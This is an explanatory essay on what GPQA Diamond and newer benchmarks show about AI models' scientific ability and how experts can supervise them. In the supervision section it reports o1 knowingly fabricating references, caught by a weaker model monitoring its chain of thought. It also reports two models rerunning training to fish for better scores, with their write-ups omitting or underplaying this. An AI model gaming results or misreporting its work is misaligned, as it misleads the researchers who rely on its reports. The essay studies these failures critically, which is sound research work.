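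The free-answer experiment is also evidence against memorization in the models it tested. A model that had memorized a question and its answer should have been able to answer without seeing the options, yet accuracy dropped sharply when the options were removed. Neither argument is much help with the newest models, which get almost everything right. If they gave the official answers to faulty questions, that would be a warning sign of memorization, although they could also do so by guessing what the question writer meant.

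### Knowledge or reasoning

Some critics accept the scores but dispute that they measure reasoning. A post on the blog From the New World argues that GPQA can't be a test of reasoning, because its makers chose questions that clever people from other fields get wrong. On this view it tests highly specific expertise, and a high score doesn't show that a model reasons better than people do.

The non-experts' failure shows that the questions require specialist knowledge, but not that knowledge is enough, since a chemist could know every fact relevant to a question and still miscount. A commenter on the post, who has a PhD in organic chemistry, praised one of the questions and suspected that most chemists with a PhD would never reach its answer, 16, without writing out all the racemates (mixtures of mirror-image molecules).

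The results from reasoning training also suggest that Diamond tests both the knowledge needed to start a question and the reasoning needed to finish it. GPT-4o already had broad scientific knowledge, yet o1 did far better. Reinforcement learning may have taught o1 some new facts, but new facts can't explain why o3-mini improved when it thought for longer.

The blog's argument about the comparison with people is stronger. An expert knows part of one field, while a language model is trained on a wide range of text from all of them. When o1 answered a question that a member of OpenAI's panel missed, it may have reasoned better or recalled a fact that the expert had never needed. Giving the experts the relevant facts and testing them again would help separate these explanations.

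## Whether beating experts on the test carries over to scientific work

When OpenAI announced o1, it wrote that the GPQA Diamond result did not mean the model was more capable than a PhD "in all respects", only that it was better at "some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve". In OpenAI's own tests, people who compared anonymous answers strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks.

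Others often repeated the claim without the caveat. Fordham University's introduction to o1 repeated the description "performing at levels comparable to PhD students". Gülen's (2025) headline, *GPT-5.2 surpasses expert PhD baseline with 92% science score*, is accurate about the test, but a PhD is mainly training in research, which GPQA doesn't measure.

Andrew White, a chemist at the non-profit FutureHouse, told *Nature* that chatbots had barely improved at supporting scientific work in the year and a half after GPT-4 came out. According to the extract on Human Progress, White thought the o1 series had changed that. A model could be more useful to scientists and still be much worse than a PhD at research.

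Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind and a Nobel laureate, called the label "PhD intelligences" nonsense in a September 2025 interview (transcript in The Singju Post, *AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science*, 2025). He accepted that models have some PhD-level abilities but said they still make simple mistakes in high school mathematics and counting, can't keep learning, and can't come up with a new hypothesis. To test the last point, he proposed giving a model only what people knew in 1901 and seeing whether it arrives at special relativity, as Einstein did in 1905. GZERO Media (2024) raised a more basic doubt the week o1 launched, asking whether "reasoning" was just marketing language for more sophisticated pattern-matching.

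### From exam questions to research tasks

In December 2025, OpenAI published FrontierScience, a test meant to be closer to real research. Former medalists and coaches from international science olympiads wrote 100 short-answer problems for it, and doctoral candidates, postdocs and professors wrote 60 research tasks. *FrontierScience*, the paper by Wang, Lin and colleagues describing the test, says each research task should take at least three to five hours. GPT-5.2, which had scored 92 percent on GPQA, got 77 percent on the olympiad problems and 25 percent on the research tasks. No other model did better on either part.

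Each research task is marked out of ten, and an answer needs seven points to pass. GPT-5 marks the answers, and Wang and colleagues found no meaningful difference between its marks and human markers'. One task asks how changing certain nitrogen atoms affects a nickel-containing dye, and which synthesis method makes the change possible. A sample answer earned a full point for explaining the limits of the traditional synthesis, but no points for the new method, because it didn't describe the key reaction correctly. The question doesn't name that reaction, so part of the score still depends on specialist knowledge.

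The fall from 92 to 25 percent probably exaggerates the difference between answering questions and doing research. OpenAI's team discarded or rewrote tasks that its own models did well on, which lowered the scores. The announcement also gives no human score, so it is unclear whether a typical PhD would pass most of these tasks or very few outside their own specialty.

GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 both scored 25 percent on the research tasks, although GPT-5.2 scored about six points higher on GPQA. This suggests that late gains on GPQA don't necessarily carry over to research. But 25 percent is only 15 of the 60 tasks, with a standard error of about 5.6 points, so the test could easily have missed a real improvement of two or three tasks.

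### Physics problems that nobody had published

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. Unlike OpenAI, they kept problems even if models could solve them. Each problem had an answer that a model could neither look up nor guess, such as a long decimal number. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web access and the ability to run code, solved 49 of the 50 at an average cost of $2.33.

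One problem asks for the Page time of a particular kind of black hole, which is roughly when information starts to come back out. The solver has to find a paper with a similar calculation in five dimensions, rework the equations for four, and solve them numerically without errors at the points where they break down. This took one of that paper's authors about a day. Gemini 3.8 Flash, with web access, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged and got the wrong answer.

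Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems, including all 34 that Gemini solved. Their best scores on Diamond are only one point apart, so those scores don't reflect this large difference in how well the models do research calculations.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that models only match patterns. The models had certainly memorized a great deal, since Astra still solved 46 problems without web access, and some of those depend on formulas from papers it could not look up. But it could not have found the final answers in those papers, because changing the conditions of a problem changes the answer in ways that are hard to predict. Leakage is still possible, since some of the specialists used AI tools to work out their solutions. Chandra and colleagues also ran each agent only once. For a score of 49 out of 50, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 89 percent to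 almost 100.

An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also did well on *PHYRD* (2026), a test based on reproducing and extending theoretical physics research. It scored a total of 140 out of 153 on 29 tasks in the "Discover" part. It was weak on a few, scoring two out of six on one high-energy physics task.

Chandra and colleagues call their problems "turn-the-crank" research, in which a physicist applies known techniques to a slightly new case. The calculation comes late in a project, after someone has chosen a theory, asked a good question about it and turned the question into something calculable. In the team's experience, agents are poor at judging which problems are interesting and at switching to a simpler related problem when the first is too hard. The team says it can't quantify these impressions and that other researchers may have had different experiences.

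### Finding something new

Epoch AI has tried to measure whether models can carry out a whole research project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way of training a language model. The test compared their work with a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Researchers had published that method too late for either model to have seen it, and the models had no internet access.

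On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Its version also made training much slower, and correcting for that reduced the figure to 15 percent. Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, fell short of the human method's result even though they had probably seen the method in training. So the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

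This is one task, and the standard for comparison was a successful human paper, which is better than an average researcher would achieve with the same budget. But Prime Intellect, an AI company, found something similar when it had several 2026 models do AI research without internet access. None produced a fundamentally new method, although the better models chose their experiments more sensibly and ran them more carefully.

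AI research as a whole seems to be progressing much faster than these experiments would suggest. METR investigated Anthropic and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from the same report that Anthropic has probably already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

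Both findings can be true, because a model that can't run a good project alone may still save researchers a great deal of time if they choose the direction and check the results. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of Epoch AI's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The best two models scored 65 percent on average by the standards Epoch applies to its own staff. In an earlier attempt by one Epoch researcher, AI had failed every task.

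Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, and that some of the people who prompted them had no formal mathematical training. Hassabis had allowed that a model might prove a statement someone gives it, so these proofs don't fully answer the complaint about new hypotheses, but they do undermine the broader suggestion that models are limited to small advances. The part of the objection that still has good support is about choosing what to work on, and in physics that support comes mostly from researchers' impressions.

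### Simple mistakes

Hassabis's point about simple mistakes is now only partly right. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The best five models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when a model had to be right on every repeated try of all four variants.

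The team built the test from questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so it overstates how often models fail in ordinary use. Mistakes in visual perception caused 73 percent of the wrong answers, which matters more to a chemist who asks a model to read a diagram than to one who types out a question.

People may no longer have an advantage over AI models on easy text questions. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 trick questions and everyday reasoning problems, has a human baseline of 83.7 percent, based on nine people. Its makers have since crossed out a statement on their website that this was better than every model tested.

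### Checking a model that is usually right

Experts are no longer more reliable than models, as they were when Rein's team built GPQA to help study AI supervision, so a disagreement between the two no longer usually means that the model is wrong.

Suppose an expert answers all 198 Diamond questions with the accuracy of OpenAI's panel, 69.7 percent. Assuming the expert and the model make mistakes independently, and wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options, the expert would disagree with o1 on about 87 questions. o1 would be right on 46 of these and the expert on 31, so each disagreement would be worth looking into. With a model that scores 96.3 percent, the expert would disagree on about 64 questions and be right on only five of them. An expert who overruled this model in every disagreement would lower the score from 96 percent to 70.

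In practice, the same questions tend to be hard for both the model and the expert, so they would disagree less often, but the expert's objections would still usually be wrong. To be useful, the expert has to examine the model's working rather than just compare answers.

Specialists can sometimes recognize when an AI model's solution is better than their own. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of Astra's answers wrong, but when the specialists looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. Correcting these errors showed that Astra's answers were right. This is encouraging, but the specialists looked again only because Astra's answers differed from theirs. In real research there may be no earlier answer to compare with.

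Even the official answers to hard tests need checking. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test that covers many subjects, and found that 16 had official answers that were wrong or physically impossible. It included only questions that need several steps of reasoning, so the error rate for the whole test may be different.

An experiment on supervision might have a non-expert read a model's argument for one answer to a GPQA question, or two models' arguments for different answers, and then choose an answer. Scoring well above the 34 percent that GPQA's non-experts got with web access would not be enough to show that the method works, because a non-expert who always agreed with one of today's models would score about 96 percent. The experiment would have to include persuasive arguments for wrong answers and count how often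 people reject them.

Another approach is to have one model read another's chain of thought. For its o1 system card, a safety report, OpenAI (2024) used GPT-4o to look for deception in about 100,000 of o1's responses. GPT-4o flagged 0.17 percent of them. In about a quarter of the flagged cases, o1 had made something up, usually a reference, and its chain of thought suggested that it knew this. Here a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but the method depends on the stronger model writing down what it is doing, so it would not catch an unintentional mistake in a derivation.

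Reading the models' reasoning also helped Owen and Bye discover that Sol and Fable 5 had both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 had described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up did not mention the reruns, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. The researchers had to check every result themselves, which took away much of the benefit of having a model do the work. Most scientists who used o1 could not have examined its reasoning in the same way, because OpenAI showed users a summary instead of the raw chain of thought.

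### Biology scores and biological risk

A model that knows more biology than most experts could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. OpenAI's system card for o1 says more generally that better reasoning "could form the basis for dangerous applications".

o1's result on Diamond adds very little to the evidence about this risk. With only 19 biology questions, the standard error of its score on them is more than ten points, and a risk assessment that relied on "beats PhD experts" would be using a result that came mostly from physics.

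OpenAI decides on safeguards under its Preparedness Framework, a set of rules for rating dangerous capabilities. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company treats all three GPT-5.6 models, including Luna, the cheapest, as having "High" capability in biological and chemical risk.

Besides knowing the answers to hard questions, someone working in a laboratory has to get materials, carry out each step properly and work out what went wrong when an experiment fails. GPQA tests none of this, and OpenAI acknowledges that FrontierScience doesn't cover work with real experimental systems either. In November 2026, the company introduced a test of 100 routine laboratory tasks that use raw experimental data. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* explains that existing tests use images chosen for scientific papers and may miss the failed experiments and ambiguous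 results of everyday work. A model that reads a blurry image correctly may help a beginner more than one that answers Diamond questions.

Mistakes matter more for beginners too. OpenAI's o1 gave made-up answers to 44 percent of the short factual questions in the SimpleQA test. The company said it needed to do more work on areas the tests did not cover, such as chemistry. An experienced biologist might notice a false detail in a protocol, while a beginner would probably follow it and fail. Such mistakes give some protection against misuse by beginners, but less as models become more accurate.

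A more direct test of the risk gives two groups of beginners the same harmless laboratory task, lets only one group use a model, and compares their success rates. If the model makes no difference, the beginners may have lacked practical skill rather than knowledge, and a higher GPQA score would not change that. A model that helps a lot could be dangerous even if its score is mediocre.
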